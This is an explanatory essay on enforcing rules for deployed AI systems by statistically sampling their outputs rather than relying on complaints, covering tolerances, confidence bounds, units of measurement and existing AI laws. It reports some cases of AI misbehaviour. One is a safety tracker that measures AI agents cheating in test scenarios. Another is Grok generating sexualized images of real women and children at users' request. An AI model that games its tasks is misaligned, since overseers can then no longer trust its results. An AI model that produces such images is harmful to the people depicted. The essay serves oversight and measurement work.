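# Statistical Sampling as a Basis for Enforcing Rules on Deployed AI Systems

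## Acting on samples instead of complaints

Statistical sampling lets regulators enforce a rule without examining everything it covers. An inspector draws items at random from a large population, checks each one, and estimates how common violations are in the whole population. US agencies already use sampling to recover overpayments from doctors and hospitals and to measure how accurately states pay out food benefits. For an AI system, the population would be the outputs it gives users. A regulator would draw a random sample of them, judge which ones break a rule, and act on the estimated share of violations.

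The usual alternative is to wait for complaints. A well-founded complaint shows that a violation happened, and often shows in detail how, but it gives almost no idea how many others there were. A random sample shows how common violations are, though it will probably miss any particular one.

Suppose a health-advice chatbot holds 10 million conversations a month, and a rule forbids it to give advice that would endanger a person who followed it. The rule binds the provider, the company that runs the chatbot. The unit is the item being counted, here a conversation. The violation rate is the share of units that break the rule in a stated period. If 100,000 of the month's conversations contain dangerous advice, the violation rate is 1%, but the regulator has difficulty enforcing the rule because nobody has a list of those conversations.

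### What complaints leave out

A violation leads to a complaint only if the user notices it, knows that a rule exists and who enforces it, and is willing to come forward. A user whom the chatbot told that chest pain was heartburn may not notice the violation, because they may recover, or get worse and blame the illness. A user who asked about an illegal drug may be unwilling to come forward. Individual users cannot notice some violations at all. If the chatbot sends men to an emergency department more readily than women with the same symptoms, each conversation may look defensible by itself, and the disparity appears only when someone compares many conversations.

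The best measurements of this gap come from American workplaces, where regulators rely heavily on complaints. David Weil and Amanda Pyles found in 2005 that complaints had prompted 78% of the 2004 inspections by the Wage and Hour Division, the federal office that enforces minimum-wage and overtime law. Grittner and Johnson's *Complaint-driven regulation* (2020) cites that figure and reports that complaints prompted 19% of inspections by the federal workplace-safety agency between 2006 and 2016, and that the commission that enforces the law against job discrimination relies on them exclusively.

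An agency could use complaints to find the worst workplaces if those workplaces produced the most complaints. Weil and Pyles tested how closely complaints follow violations of the Fair Labor Standards Act, which covers pay, and the Occupational Safety and Health Act, and found a poor match. *Exploring the Complaints and Compliance Gap under U.S. Workplace Policies*, which covers the same two statutes, reports that complaint rates vary greatly between industries and that compliance explains only a relatively small part of the variation.

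Weil (2010), in *Improving Workplace Conditions through Strategic Enforcement*, a report to the Wage and Hour Division, cites his and Pyles's conservative estimate of about 130 overtime violations for every complaint. This ratio varies tremendously from industry to industry, so a regulator cannot estimate violations by simply multiplying complaints by 130. The regulator would need to know each industry's ratio, and finding it means measuring violations in some other way.

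Inspectors who rely on complaints can overlook the industries where violations are most common. Researchers at Rutgers (2022) estimated minimum-wage violations by industry in Oregon from a national household survey and compared them with complaints to the state's labour bureau. Several of the industries with the highest estimated violation rates had among the lowest complaint rates. Private households, which employ cleaners and carers, had the highest estimated violation rate, at 26.3%.

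In *Labor Standards Compliance and Worker Complaints*, Weil, Costa and Schneider (2026) asked retail and food-service workers about both violations and complaints. Violations affected 38% of them. Of those affected, 26.5% complained, mostly to their own managers, and 1.4% reported to a state or federal agency. For every 1,000 workers, that is about 380 who experience a violation, 100 who complain to anyone, and five who report to the government. Fear of retaliation explains much of the silence. Union members complained to the government at eight times the rate of other workers, so two workplaces with identical violations could look very different to an agency that relies on complaints.

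Regulators do not pursue even all the complaints they receive. GAO's *Fair Labor Standards Act*, a report by the US Congress's audit office, found that the Labor Department declined to pursue about 20% of wage complaints between 2014 and 2019. The share varied widely by region, and the department did not systematically track its reasons for declining.

The 130 and the 1.4% describe workers and should not be applied to chatbot users. A worker with a wage violation has a payslip and usually some idea of what the hours were worth, whereas someone who asks a chatbot for medical advice generally does so because they cannot judge the answer. This is a reason to expect a wider gap between violations and complaints for AI, though it is an inference rather than a measurement.

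The arithmetic is simple. Leaving aside unfounded complaints, the number of complaints equals the number of units, times the violation rate, times the share of violations that users report. Here are two chatbots that look identical to a regulator who counts complaints:

| | Service A | Service B |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations a month | 10 million | 10 million |
| Violation rate | 0.1% | 2% |
| Violations | 10,000 | 200,000 |
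| Share of violations reported | 5% | 0.25% |
| Complaints | 500 | 500 |

Service B breaks the rule twenty times as often. Its users may report a smaller share of violations because they are younger, or because the complaint form is four menus deep. A provider could improve its record by making the form harder to find, without improving its chatbot. Even with 5,000 complaints for each service, the regulator could not work out the violation rates without knowing what share of violations users report.

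### What a random sample adds

A random sample is a set of units picked by chance, where every unit has a known probability of selection. In the simplest version, all the probabilities are equal. A random sample of conversations avoids the bias of complaints because selection doesn't depend on whether a user noticed a problem or dared to report it.

Suppose the regulator draws 1,000 of the chatbot's 10 million conversations, and reviewers find dangerous advice in 18. The estimate for the whole month is then 1.8%, or 180,000 conversations. A different sample might have contained 14 or 23. Sampling error is the difference between the estimate and the true rate that arises from chance in which conversations are drawn. Its typical size here is √(0.018 × 0.982 / 1,000), about 0.0042, or 0.42 percentage points. Quadrupling the sample would halve it. The total number of conversations has little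 effect, so a sample of 1,000 from a service a tenth the size would be about as precise.

Suppose the rule sets a tolerance, the highest violation rate it permits, of 1%. The estimate of 1.8% is above that, but an unlucky sample from a compliant chatbot might be too. To allow for this, the regulator computes a lower confidence bound on the true rate. At the 95% level, the bound will be higher than the true rate in no more than 5% of audits. With 18 violations in 1,000, it is about 1.2%, which is still above the tolerance, so the sample supports a finding that the provider is in breach. With 15 violations, the estimate would be 1.5% but the lower bound would be about 0.9%, so the sample would not support that finding. A sample of this size needs at least 16 violations to support it.

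An audit can still make two kinds of mistake. A false finding occurs when it finds a breach by a provider whose true rate is within the tolerance. If the chatbot's true rate is exactly 1%, a sample of 1,000 will contain 16 or more violations just under 5% of the time. A missed breach occurs when the true rate is above the tolerance but the audit fails to establish it. About 15% of audits would miss a true rate of 2%, which is double what the rule allows. About 57% would miss a rate of 1.5%, so a provider with one and a half times the permitted rate would avoid a finding more often than not. Requiring stronger evidence reduces false findings but increases missed breaches, while a larger sample can reduce both.

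These figures assume that reviewers judge every conversation correctly and that the regulator can sample from all of them, and both conditions are hard to meet. It is also unclear whether a court would accept an estimate as proof. Sampling is also likely to miss very rare failures. If only five of the 10 million conversations contain a disastrous output, a sample of 1,000 has about one chance in 2,000 of including any of them, so regulators will still need incident reports for rare catastrophes.

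### Judging a system by its error rate

Acting on a rate also changes what counts as failure. The legal scholar Evelyn Douek worked out much of the reasoning for content moderation on social media. In *Governing Online Speech*, Douek (2021) describes an older view she calls "posts-as-trumps", in which the right to speak attaches to each post and overrides other interests. In her account, the major platforms have largely replaced this view with proportionality, which means weighing speech against the other interests at stake, and probability, which means accepting that any rule enforced at their scale will produce errors.

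The argument from probability starts from the fact that a platform making millions of decisions will get some wrong whatever it does. Removing posts more readily catches more harmful ones but also takes down more innocent ones, and removing them less readily does the reverse. Any rule the platform chooses will therefore produce some mix of the two errors, so a single wrong decision, even a glaring one, is poor evidence that it chose badly. Judging the choice requires knowing how often each kind of error occurs. The same is true of the health chatbot, which could avoid all dangerous advice by refusing every medical question but would then be useless to the people it was built for.

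In an interview on Tech Policy Press' *The Sunday Show*, Douek said the paper grew out of her frustration with endless stories about individual posts, though she granted that decisions about those posts are very important. *Of Systems Thinking and Straw Men*, a reply to her later *Harvard Law Review* article, disputes her picture of earlier scholarship as preoccupied with high-profile cases.

A more practical objection is that a violation rate within the tolerance, say 0.4%, doesn't help a user who was hospitalized because of a chatbot's bad advice. With a tolerance of 1% and 10 million conversations a month, there could be 100,000 violations a month without any action against the provider, and each may affect someone. An overall rate can also hide violations that are concentrated in one group of users. If 2% of conversations are in one minority language and all the violations occur there,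 an overall rate of 1% means that half of the conversations in that language contain violations.

The objection is right about redress, but the case for sampling still holds. A regulator can use a tolerance to decide when to act against a provider without using it to decide what the provider owes someone it has hurt. The two would conflict only if the law let a provider answer an injured user's claim by citing its good average, and sampling doesn't require the law to allow that.

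Regulators that measure violation rates can still use complaints. Weil proposed sorting industries by both their complaint rate and their violation rate to decide how hard to pursue each complaint. A complaint from an industry with many violations and few complaints would get a fuller investigation than usual, because it may be the only sign of a larger problem. Complaints might get less investigation in industries with few violations. A regulator with sampled violation rates for a dozen chatbots could treat users' complaints the same way.

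### What sets enforcement in motion under current AI law

AI statutes mostly rely on people coming forward or on documents the provider prepares. The California Legislature's *SB 53*, which covers the most capable models, sets up a channel for developers and members of the public to report a "critical safety incident". New York's RAISE Act has a similar channel. Developers there must report within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). New York's attorney general enforces the act, and IRMI notes that private individuals cannot sue under it.

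Such reports concern disasters. Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) imposes the same kind of duty and sets a high threshold. It defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident in which a model helps to make a weapon of mass destruction, commits a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escapes control. The other reportable incidents involve stolen or altered models, loss of control, or a model deceiving its developer. The health chatbot could give dangerous advice in 180,000 conversations a month without triggering a mandatory report.

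Audits come closer to sampling, since an auditor investigates without waiting for a complaint. Starting in January 2028, an Illinois act will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor gets access to all materials "reasonably necessary", reports on whether the developer has substantially complied with the act's requirements on safety frameworks and disclosure, and assesses the developer's internal controls in detail. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The act does not require a random sample of outputs. It leaves the choice of method largely open, but the auditor has to describe the method used.

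California's SB 1119, as given in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), requires companion chatbot operators that admit children to take reasonable measures against a long list of outputs, including encouragement of self-harm, simulated romantic interest and excessive flattery. Such outputs could be counted in a sample, but the act's audits examine internal controls, policies and documentation. These audits start by 2029 for the largest operators and recur every two years. The phrase "representative samples" in the act refers to the children and parents on whom operators must test the interface. Enforcement can also begin with a complaint to the attorney general, who must set up a way to receive complaints by 2028. Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and $15,000 for each intentional one, and a child who suffers actual harm can sue.

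The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to carry out post-market monitoring, which means collecting and analysing data on how those systems perform in use, under a plan the provider draws up. For general-purpose models, the European Commission can demand documents and information. A provider could include random sampling in its monitoring plan, and the Commission could ask for the results of any sampling a company had done, but neither provision requires sampling.

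An auditor in Illinois or California could draw a random sample anyway, if the right of access turned out to cover users' conversations, but would have no threshold to compare the resulting estimate with. SB 1119 requires "reasonable measures" against flattery and false claims of sentience, but doesn't specify how many such outputs per million would show that the measures were unreasonable.

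## Writing a rule as a permitted violation rate

To enforce a rule by sampling, a regulator has to write it as a permitted violation rate. The ban on dangerous advice from the health chatbot is too vague for this, because reviewers would disagree about which advice is dangerous. Suppose the regulator adopts a narrower rule: in any calendar month, at most 1% of the chatbot's conversations may advise a user to change a prescribed dose without consulting a clinician. If the chatbot has 10 million conversations a month, up to 100,000 of them may give this advice. The chatbot and the 1% limit are both hypothetical.

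The regulator could have written this rule to count answers or users instead of conversations, cover only conversations about medicines, measure over a day or a quarter, or give serious violations more weight. These choices can determine whether a provider is in breach, even if the chatbot stays the same.

### Choosing the unit

Social media companies have for years measured violation rates in live use by counting views. YouTube's "violative view rate" is the share of video views in a quarter that went to videos breaking its rules, excluding spam. Google's *Transparency Report* puts it at 0.63% to 0.72% in the last quarter of 2017 and 0.08% to 0.09% in the last quarter of 2024. *YouTube's Violative View Rate Methodology* (Barnett, 2021), a review that Google commissioned and paid for, defines a view as one person watching a video for any length of time. Because YouTube samples views, a video's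 chance of selection is proportional to its number of views.

Counting videos instead of views would give a very different rate. If a site has 1,000 videos and a million views, and ten of the videos break the rules, the rate by video is 1% however often those ten are watched. The rate by view is 0.05% if each of the ten got 50 views, but over 10% if one of them got 100,000.

Meta's measure, which it calls prevalence, is also a share of views. Facebook's *Hard Questions* (2018) explains that hate speech seen a million times in ten minutes is far worse than hate speech seen ten times in half an hour. Facebook (2019) compares prevalence to the concentration of a pollutant in the air. The company also reports a "proactive rate", the share of content it acted on that it found before users reported it. For hate speech, this rate was over 97% in 2021, but it doesn't count content the company missed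 (Facebook, 2021).

A chatbot's answer usually has one reader, so the choice for a chatbot is mostly between answers, conversations and users. Suppose the health chatbot has 4 million users in a month and gives eight answers in an average conversation. In 150,000 conversations, each with a different user, one answer breaks the dose rule:

| Unit | Units with a violation | All units | Violation rate |
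|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | 150,000 | 80 million | 0.19% |
| Conversation | 150,000 | 10 million | 1.5% |
| User | 150,000 | 4 million | 3.75% |

With a tolerance of 1%, the provider easily complies if the rate is measured by answer but is in breach if it is measured by conversation or by user. If the same 150,000 conversations had come from 30,000 people with five each, the rate by user would fall to 0.75% and the other two rates would stay the same. Published figures also differ by unit. According to heise online's *ChatGPT*, OpenAI estimated in 2025 that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users and 0.01% of messages showed signs of a mental health problem such as psychosis or mania.

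For the dose rule, the conversation is probably the best unit. An answer such as "yes, that should be fine" can't be judged without the question before it, and OpenAI notes that signs of risk can be spread across messages. Long conversations need particular attention because, according to OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most*, ChatGPT's safeguards can become less reliable as an exchange goes on. A reviewer who reads whole conversations can notice this decline.

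The rule then has to define where a conversation ends. If the provider made the chatbot open a new conversation whenever the topic changed, the 10 million conversations might become 20 million, and the rate would drop from 1.5% to 0.75% with no change in the advice. The regulator could prevent this by defining a conversation as, for example, all the messages between the chatbot and one user in a day.

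### Choosing the denominator and the period

The denominator is the total that the regulator divides by. If only 2 million of the chatbot's conversations concern prescribed medicines, then 150,000 violations amount to 1.5% of all conversations but 7.5% of the relevant ones. Dividing by all conversations is easier, but the provider can then lower its rate by attracting harmless use, for example by adding a popular recipe feature. Dividing by only the relevant conversations prevents this, but someone has to decide which ones are relevant, and will make mistakes.

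Meta's error figures show how a broad denominator can make an error rate look small. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) states that Meta wrongly removed less than 0.1% of the hundreds of billions of pieces of content that people produced on Facebook and Instagram in a quarter. If the total were 200 billion, that rate would allow nearly 200 million wrongful removals. Someone whose post was removed would learn more from the share of removals that were mistaken, which must be higher because Meta removes only a fraction of what people post.

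The period matters because a provider can comply over a long period despite a short failure. Suppose a faulty update raises the chatbot's violation rate to 4% for three days, and the rate is 0.6% for the other 27 days of the month. The monthly rate is about 0.94%, so the provider complies, despite about 40,000 violations in those three days. A daily limit would reveal the failure, but the regulator would need an adequate sample every day. Some platforms sample daily. YouTube averages its daily estimates into a quarterly rate, weighting each day by its views, and *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (2026) describes a system that estimates each day's prevalence separately.

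Comparing violation rates across periods also requires a stable definition of a violation. YouTube tightened its policy on online gambling in early 2025, which slightly raised its violative view rate, according to Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes*. On Instagram, the reported prevalence of nudity and sexual activity rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% in late 2025, which Meta attributes to changes in how it trained reviewers and organised their work. Better measurement had raised the same figure earlier that year, with no real increase in views, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025). A change like this could put a provider just under its tolerance in breach, so the regulator should fix the grading instructions along with the permitted rate.

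### Weighting violations by severity

A simple violation rate counts advice to double a dose of warfarin, a blood thinner that can cause fatal bleeding, the same as advice to skip a prescribed vitamin tablet. The regulator could instead give each violation a weight based on its severity, add up the weights and divide by the number of conversations in the sample. Suppose a minor violation counts as 1 and a serious one as 10. A sample of 1,000 conversations with eight minor violations and one serious one has a weighted rate of 0.018 per conversation. A sample of the same size with four minor violations and five serious ones has a weighted rate of 0.054, although both samples have a simple violation rate of 0.9%.

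The weighted score is no longer a share of conversations, so the regulator would have to set the tolerance in points and defend giving a serious violation a weight of 10 rather than 5 or 50. Chance also affects the score more, because one extra serious violation in the sample moves it as much as ten minor ones. I expect most regulators would find it easier to defend two separate limits, such as 1% for all violations and 0.1% for serious ones. Where audience size matters, such as when the provider publishes some of the chatbot's answers on a public page, the regulator could also weight each answer by its number of views, as the platforms do.

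### Pass marks in China's AI standards

China already applies sampled pass rates to generative AI, but only to test questions and training data. The country's national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, published *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (TC260-003) in 2024. The document defines a "sampling qualified rate" as the percentage of samples that contain none of 31 listed risks. These include incitement to subvert the state, age discrimination and, for services such as medical information, content that grossly contradicts common scientific knowledge. Providers assess themselves or hire a third party, and submit the assessment report when they file their service with the authorities.

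| Sampled material | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to questions covering the 31 risks | 1,000 questions | At least 90% free of the risks |
| Answers to questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
| Answers to questions the model should not refuse | 300 questions | At most 5% refused |
| Training data that people check | 4,000 items | At least 96% qualified |
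| Training data that software checks | 10% of the data | At least 98% qualified |

The two refusal tests work as a pair, so a model cannot pass by refusing everything.

A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, has since adopted the same thresholds. *Cybersecurity Technology* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025) took effect on 1 November 2025. It includes the 90% threshold in its main requirements and describes the sampling in an appendix of reference methods. Providers now check 4,000 training items for each type of data, such as text or images.

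Both documents set looser duties once a service is running. Providers must monitor what users enter, evaluate the model regularly, fix the problems they find and reassess safety after important updates. Under the reference methods in GB/T 45654-2025, an assessor checks that the plans, logs and records for these duties exist. Neither document sets a pass rate for the answers that real users receive.

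The 90% mark applies to test questions about the listed risks, while most users ask about other things, so it doesn't mean that China accepts risky content in one conversation out of ten. The rate of risky content in actual use could be far lower than in the test, or higher for a service whose users ask mainly about a subject the test barely covers.

The marks also have two statistical weaknesses. Assessors compare the sample's rate with the pass mark without a confidence bound, so a model whose true rate is exactly 90% would pass about half the time. The single mark also pools all 31 risks. The question bank must contain at least 2,000 questions, but only 50 have to concern terrorism and extremism. With a bank of the minimum size, a model could fail all 50 and lose only about 2.5 percentage points.

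### Having an authority fix the acceptable rate

Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, argue that no major regulatory framework states acceptable risk in quantitative terms. They overlook the Chinese pass marks, but their criticism is fair for the EU's AI Act and the main voluntary framework in the United States. They propose certification in two stages. First, a public authority sets an acceptable failure probability and the domain of inputs it applies to. Then, before release, the developer must use a statistical test to show that the system's failure rate in that domain is within the limit.

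Levy and Perl separate the stages because engineers cannot work out an acceptable failure rate from test results. Someone has to decide how much harm is tolerable, and they want this decision made in public and in advance. They follow the example of aviation, where a safety-critical function such as flight control may have a failure probability of at most one in a billion per hour.

The authority can divide its overall limit among different kinds of failure. Levy and Perl call this risk budgeting and illustrate it with an automatic braking system that must handle glare, scratched lenses and sensor noise. Each condition gets its own limit, and the sum of these limits, weighted by how often each condition arises, must not exceed the overall limit. For the chatbot, suppose 5% of conversations are about missed doses, 10% are about side effects and 85% are about other things. Limits of 8%, 4%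 and 0.2% would contribute 0.4, 0.4 and 0.17 percentage points, for a total of 0.97%, just within the overall limit.

The second stage is harder to apply to a chatbot. The test starts from inputs the system already handles correctly and measures how often small changes to them cause a failure, so it could miss a chatbot that gives bad dose advice however the user phrases the question. Its guarantee also depends on certain scores from the system following a normal distribution, and Levy and Perl acknowledge that scores from language models often don't when the input contains typing errors. A regulator could keep the first stage and replace this test with a random sample of real conversations.

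### Stating the whole claim

A tolerance also needs an expiry date and a description of the system it covers. deVadoss (2026), in *Conformance as a Distribution*, combines these in a "conformance claim" with eight terms. The right-hand column applies them to the chatbot:

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration | The exact model version, prompts, tools, memory and resource limits, identified by a digital fingerprint | The version in service on 1 March |
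| Declared mixture | The context mix, meaning the shares of different kinds of use, as the provider declares it | 20% about medicines, 80% other |
| Failure threshold | The tolerance | 1% |
| Certification level | The highest acceptable chance of certifying a system that is at or above the threshold | 5% |
| Monitoring level | The error level for the monitoring that follows certification | 5% |
| Horizon | The number of uses after which the claim expires | 30 million conversations |
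| Fallback | What takes over when the claim lapses | Referring dose questions to a pharmacist |
| Permissible policy class | The set of operating policies that the claim allows | Answering, or referring the user to a clinician |

The provider claims that this configuration, used in this mixture, fails less often than the threshold. A new audit certifies the claim, and monitoring continues until the horizon. The fallback takes over if the monitoring raises an alarm, the configuration no longer matches, or the claim expires.

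The mixture is part of the claim because the overall violation rate is an average over kinds of use, Σ q_c p_c, where q_c is the share of use in context c and p_c is the violation rate there. Suppose the chatbot breaks the dose rule in 6% of conversations about medicines and 0.1% of others. If a fifth of its conversations are about medicines, the overall rate is 0.2 × 6% + 0.8 × 0.1%, or 1.28%. If a tenth are, the rate is 0.69%. A provider that complies with the rule could therefore come to breach it because its users' questions changed. The provider also has a reason to declare a favourable mixture, as discussed in a later section.

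The claim puts the burden of proof on the provider. In the audit described earlier, the regulator had to show that the true rate was above 1%, which took at least 16 violations in 1,000 conversations. For certification, the provider has to show that the true rate is no higher than 1%, which at the same sample size and 95% level allows at most four violations. A count of five to 15 is not enough to show either compliance or breach. The rule has to specify what happens in that range, and providers will care about that clause as much as about the tolerance.

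deVadoss contrasts this with the EU's AI Act, under which a high-risk system undergoes a conformity assessment before it reaches the market and again if someone substantially modifies it. The Act does not state how confident anyone should be in the result. The conformance claim fills that gap on paper, but so far deVadoss has tested it only in simulations, which involved no real AI system and assumed that graders make no mistakes.

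### Whether a tolerance permits violations

A 1% tolerance seems to permit the provider to give 100,000 pieces of bad dose advice a month. Levy and Perl answer this kind of objection by comparing the tolerance to a speed limit. Drivers who obey the limit still have accidents, and society has implicitly accepted some of them in exchange for mobility. Levy and Perl argue that choosing a failure rate for an AI system is a similar decision, but a more honest one because it is explicit.

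The comparison is imperfect because a driver under the limit has broken no rule, whereas each of the 100,000 conversations contains the advice that the regulator wants to prevent. But a limit of zero would not remove the tolerance. Any chatbot with 10 million conversations a month would almost certainly exceed that limit, so the regulator would have to choose which providers to pursue, and providers would face an unpublished tolerance. For a few harms, even this argument may not justify a permitted rate, and a later section covers those.

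The law can meet much of the objection by forbidding every instance of the advice and using the 1% only to decide when the regulator seeks a penalty. This keeps injured users' claims separate from the 1% threshold, but that could become harder if courts came to treat a certified failure rate as a benchmark, as Levy and Perl suggest they might.

A fixed tolerance also weakens the incentive to keep violations low. A provider with a violation rate of 0.3% could save money by letting it rise to 0.9%, adding 60,000 violations a month, and still comply. The regulator could limit this by lowering the tolerance as the technology improves. A tolerance left at 0.7%, close to YouTube's rate at the end of 2017, would have been about eight times YouTube's actual rate seven years later. The regulator could set the initial tolerance by measuring existing services, since many uses of AI have no accident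 record to base it on.

### Groups that an average can hide

A system can be within its overall tolerance while one small group, like the minority-language users in the earlier example, has a far higher violation rate than everyone else. deVadoss calculated how likely an audit is to pass such a system. In his example, the tolerance is 5%, and the violation rate is 15% for the small group and 2% for everyone else. An audit of 400 randomly chosen items passes the system if it finds 11 violations or fewer.

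| Group's share of all items | Overall violation rate | Chance of passing with 400 items | Chance of passing with 1,600 items | Total items needed for a guarantee to the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.1% | 85% | About 100% | 31,200 |
| 5% | 2.7% | 63% | 99.8% | 6,240 |
| 10% | 3.3% | 33% | 91% | 3,120 |
| 20% | 4.6% | 4% | 9% | 1,560 |

A larger audit makes a pass more likely, which is correct for a test of the average, because the average is below 5%. It stays below 5% as long as the group makes up less than about 23% of the items.

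The last column shows the sample size needed to check the group itself. An audit needs 312 items from a group to have an 80% chance of certifying it when its violation rate is acceptable. If the group accounts for 1% of all items, a sample drawn in proportion to use must contain 31,200 items to include about that many from the group. An audit of 400 would include about four items from the group. Even an audit that found no violations would need 72 items from the group to certify it at the confidence level deVadoss uses.

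The auditor needs a much smaller sample if the group's conversations can be identified before sampling, because 312 drawn directly from the group would be enough. Identifying them is fairly easy for a group defined by language. It is harder for a group such as insulin users, since the provider may have no record of who takes insulin, and a search for drug names would miss people who write only "my injection".

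The regulator also has to name the groups in advance, because among enough groups some will look bad by chance. Testing many groups at once requires stricter evidence for each, and therefore larger samples. In deVadoss's scheme, the regulator chooses the groups and the provider pays for the extra sampling. If nobody will pay for it, he wants the rule to state plainly that its guarantee covers only the average.

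## Getting outputs to sample from

To check the health chatbot against its 1% limit, a regulator needs conversations to read. It draws them from a list or stream called the sampling frame, and its estimate applies only to the conversations in that frame. If the frame leaves out conversations from the chatbot's phone app, even a perfect random sample can't measure the advice people get there.

| Source | What it covers | What it misses | Who can obtain it | Cost in privacy |
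|---|---|---|---|---|
| The provider's logs | Nearly all outputs given to real users | Deleted or never-stored conversations, and copies of the model that others run | The provider, and authorities or courts that can compel it | High, because users expected nobody to read them |
| Public outputs | Whatever appears openly, such as images on social media | All private use, and posts removed before collection | Anyone, if the platform tolerates collection | Low for the person who posted, sometimes severe for people in the pictures |
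| An auditor's test questions | Any situation the auditor thinks of | The mix of questions that real users ask | Anyone with an account | Almost none |
| Donated conversations | Volunteers' real conversations | Everyone who doesn't volunteer | Researchers who can recruit users | Moderate, because donors agree but the people they mention don't |

### What providers can measure in their own logs

Logs are the most complete record of deployment traffic, meaning the outputs that real users receive, but they have gaps. Users delete conversations, some business customers have contracts that forbid storage, and a company that publishes its model's weights never sees what other people's copies produce. If users delete frightening conversations more often than dull ones, estimates based on the logs will also be biased. A regulator could close some of these gaps by having the provider copy randomly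 chosen conversations into a separate store as they happen.

OpenAI has used its live traffic to estimate how often rare kinds of conversation occur. In October 2025 it estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations containing explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, so this was about 1.2 million people a week. OpenAI also estimated that 0.05% of messages contained explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent.

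These figures describe what users wrote, while a rule for chatbots would apply to ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI also estimated that an update had reduced unsatisfactory answers on mental health by 65% to 80%, depending on the topic, but the reduction alone does not show how often answers were still unsatisfactory. A 65% cut could take the rate from 10% to 3.5%, or from 1% to 0.35%, and only the second system would comply with a 1% tolerance. OpenAI chose the definitions and ran the classifiers itself, and no outsider could draw a second sample to check the result.

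Outsiders have obtained logs through the courts. In The New York Times's copyright case against OpenAI, a US judge ordered the company in November 2025 to hand over 20 million randomly sampled ChatGPT conversations, with identifying details removed. OpenAI objected that almost all of them had nothing to do with the case. The order is a partial precedent for compelling a random sample of logs, though it came from a private lawsuit. Users might also worry about such orders, because removing names does little to protect the identity of someone who has described a rare illness, an employer and a small town.

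### Why a test rate is not a deployment rate

An auditor with an ordinary account can ask a chatbot test questions without reading anyone's private conversations. The questions can also cover rare situations, such as a user who takes both insulin and a blood thinner. However, the measured violation rate depends on which questions the auditor picks.

In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which publishes results from its own safety tests. One test measures how often AI agents (models that carry out tasks rather than just answer) cheat in 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Differences this large are useful to someone choosing a model, but they don't mean Gemini 3.8 Flash cheats on 62.8% of the tasks its users give it.

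Suppose one real task in 500 offers an opportunity to cheat like those in the scenarios. If the model took these opportunities as often as it did in the tests, it would cheat in these ways in about 0.13% of real tasks. Its overall rate of cheating could be higher, because real work may offer ways to cheat that no scenario covers. The one in 500 is an invented figure, and finding the real one requires examining deployment traffic, since more testing would not reveal it.

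OpenAI's mental health work has the same limitation. OpenAI judged 91% of its updated model's answers satisfactory on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm. OpenAI chose conversations that were likely to draw bad answers, so the 9% judged unsatisfactory is a poor guide to the failure rate among ordinary users.

An auditor can learn more from test results by also knowing the context mix, meaning how common each kind of conversation is. Test questions might give the auditor the health chatbot's violation rate in conversations about medicines, if they resemble what users type, including the misspellings, missing details and worried follow-ups. But the auditor has to use the logs to find the share of conversations that concern medicines, and that share can determine whether the provider complies.

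### Conversations that users donate

Researchers who can't get logs can study real conversations that users donate. For *WildChat* (2024), Zhao, Ren and colleagues collected a million conversations by giving people free access to ChatGPT if they agreed to share what they typed. They caution that many of these people probably worked in computing, because the chatbot was on a website for developers, and that anonymous access may have attracted people with questions they would avoid asking elsewhere.

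Volunteers bias a violation rate in much the same way as complainants do. Suppose 1.5% of the health chatbot's conversations break the dose rule, and people donate those conversations half as often as others because they find them embarrassing. The violation rate among donated conversations will then be about 0.76%, which is within the tolerance. Collecting ten times as many donations would make the estimate more precise but would not remove the bias. The bias could also run the other way if angry users donated most often. Donations are better for discovering kinds of failure that nobody had thought to test for than for estimating rates.

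### The Grok images of January 2026

Outsiders can sometimes get outputs without going through the provider, by sampling what a system publishes. Three groups did this with Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. Grok has an account on the social media platform X, where it answers users in public. In late December 2025, X began letting users edit posted images with Grok in one click. Users asked the chatbot to undress women and children in real photographs, or to put them in bikinis, and it posted the results.

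Grok posted 311,762 images in the nine days before 31 December and more than 4.4 million in the following nine. The New York Times article *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports these counts, which come from the analytics company Tweet Binder.

The earliest sample appeared in *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), a report from the non-profit AI Forensics. A larger effort followed on 22 January, when the Times published its estimate alongside *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026), from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a non-profit that studies online hate.

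| | Bouchaud, for AI Forensics | CCDH | Conger and colleagues, for the Times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates of the images | 25 December to 1 January | 29 December to 8 January | 1 to 7 January |
| Images examined | 20,000 | 20,000, drawn at random | 525,000 |
| What counted | A person in minimal attire, such as underwear or a bikini | A photorealistic person in a sexual pose or situation, or in underwear, swimwear or similar, or an image with sexual fluids | A sexualized image of a woman |
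| Who judged | Google's Gemini model, with 100 images checked by hand | An AI tool, with likely images of children checked by hand | Two AI models, with a selection checked by hand |
| Share that counted | 53% | 65% | At least 41% |
| Estimated total | None | About 3 million of 4.6 million | At least 1.8 million of 4.4 million |

The Times's total of 1.8 million and CCDH's total of 3 million differ mainly because the groups were counting different things, which made up 41% of images in the Times's estimate and 65% in CCDH's. CCDH's period was also two days longer, but that explains little of the gap. Applying the Times's 41% to CCDH's larger number of images gives only about 1.9 million.

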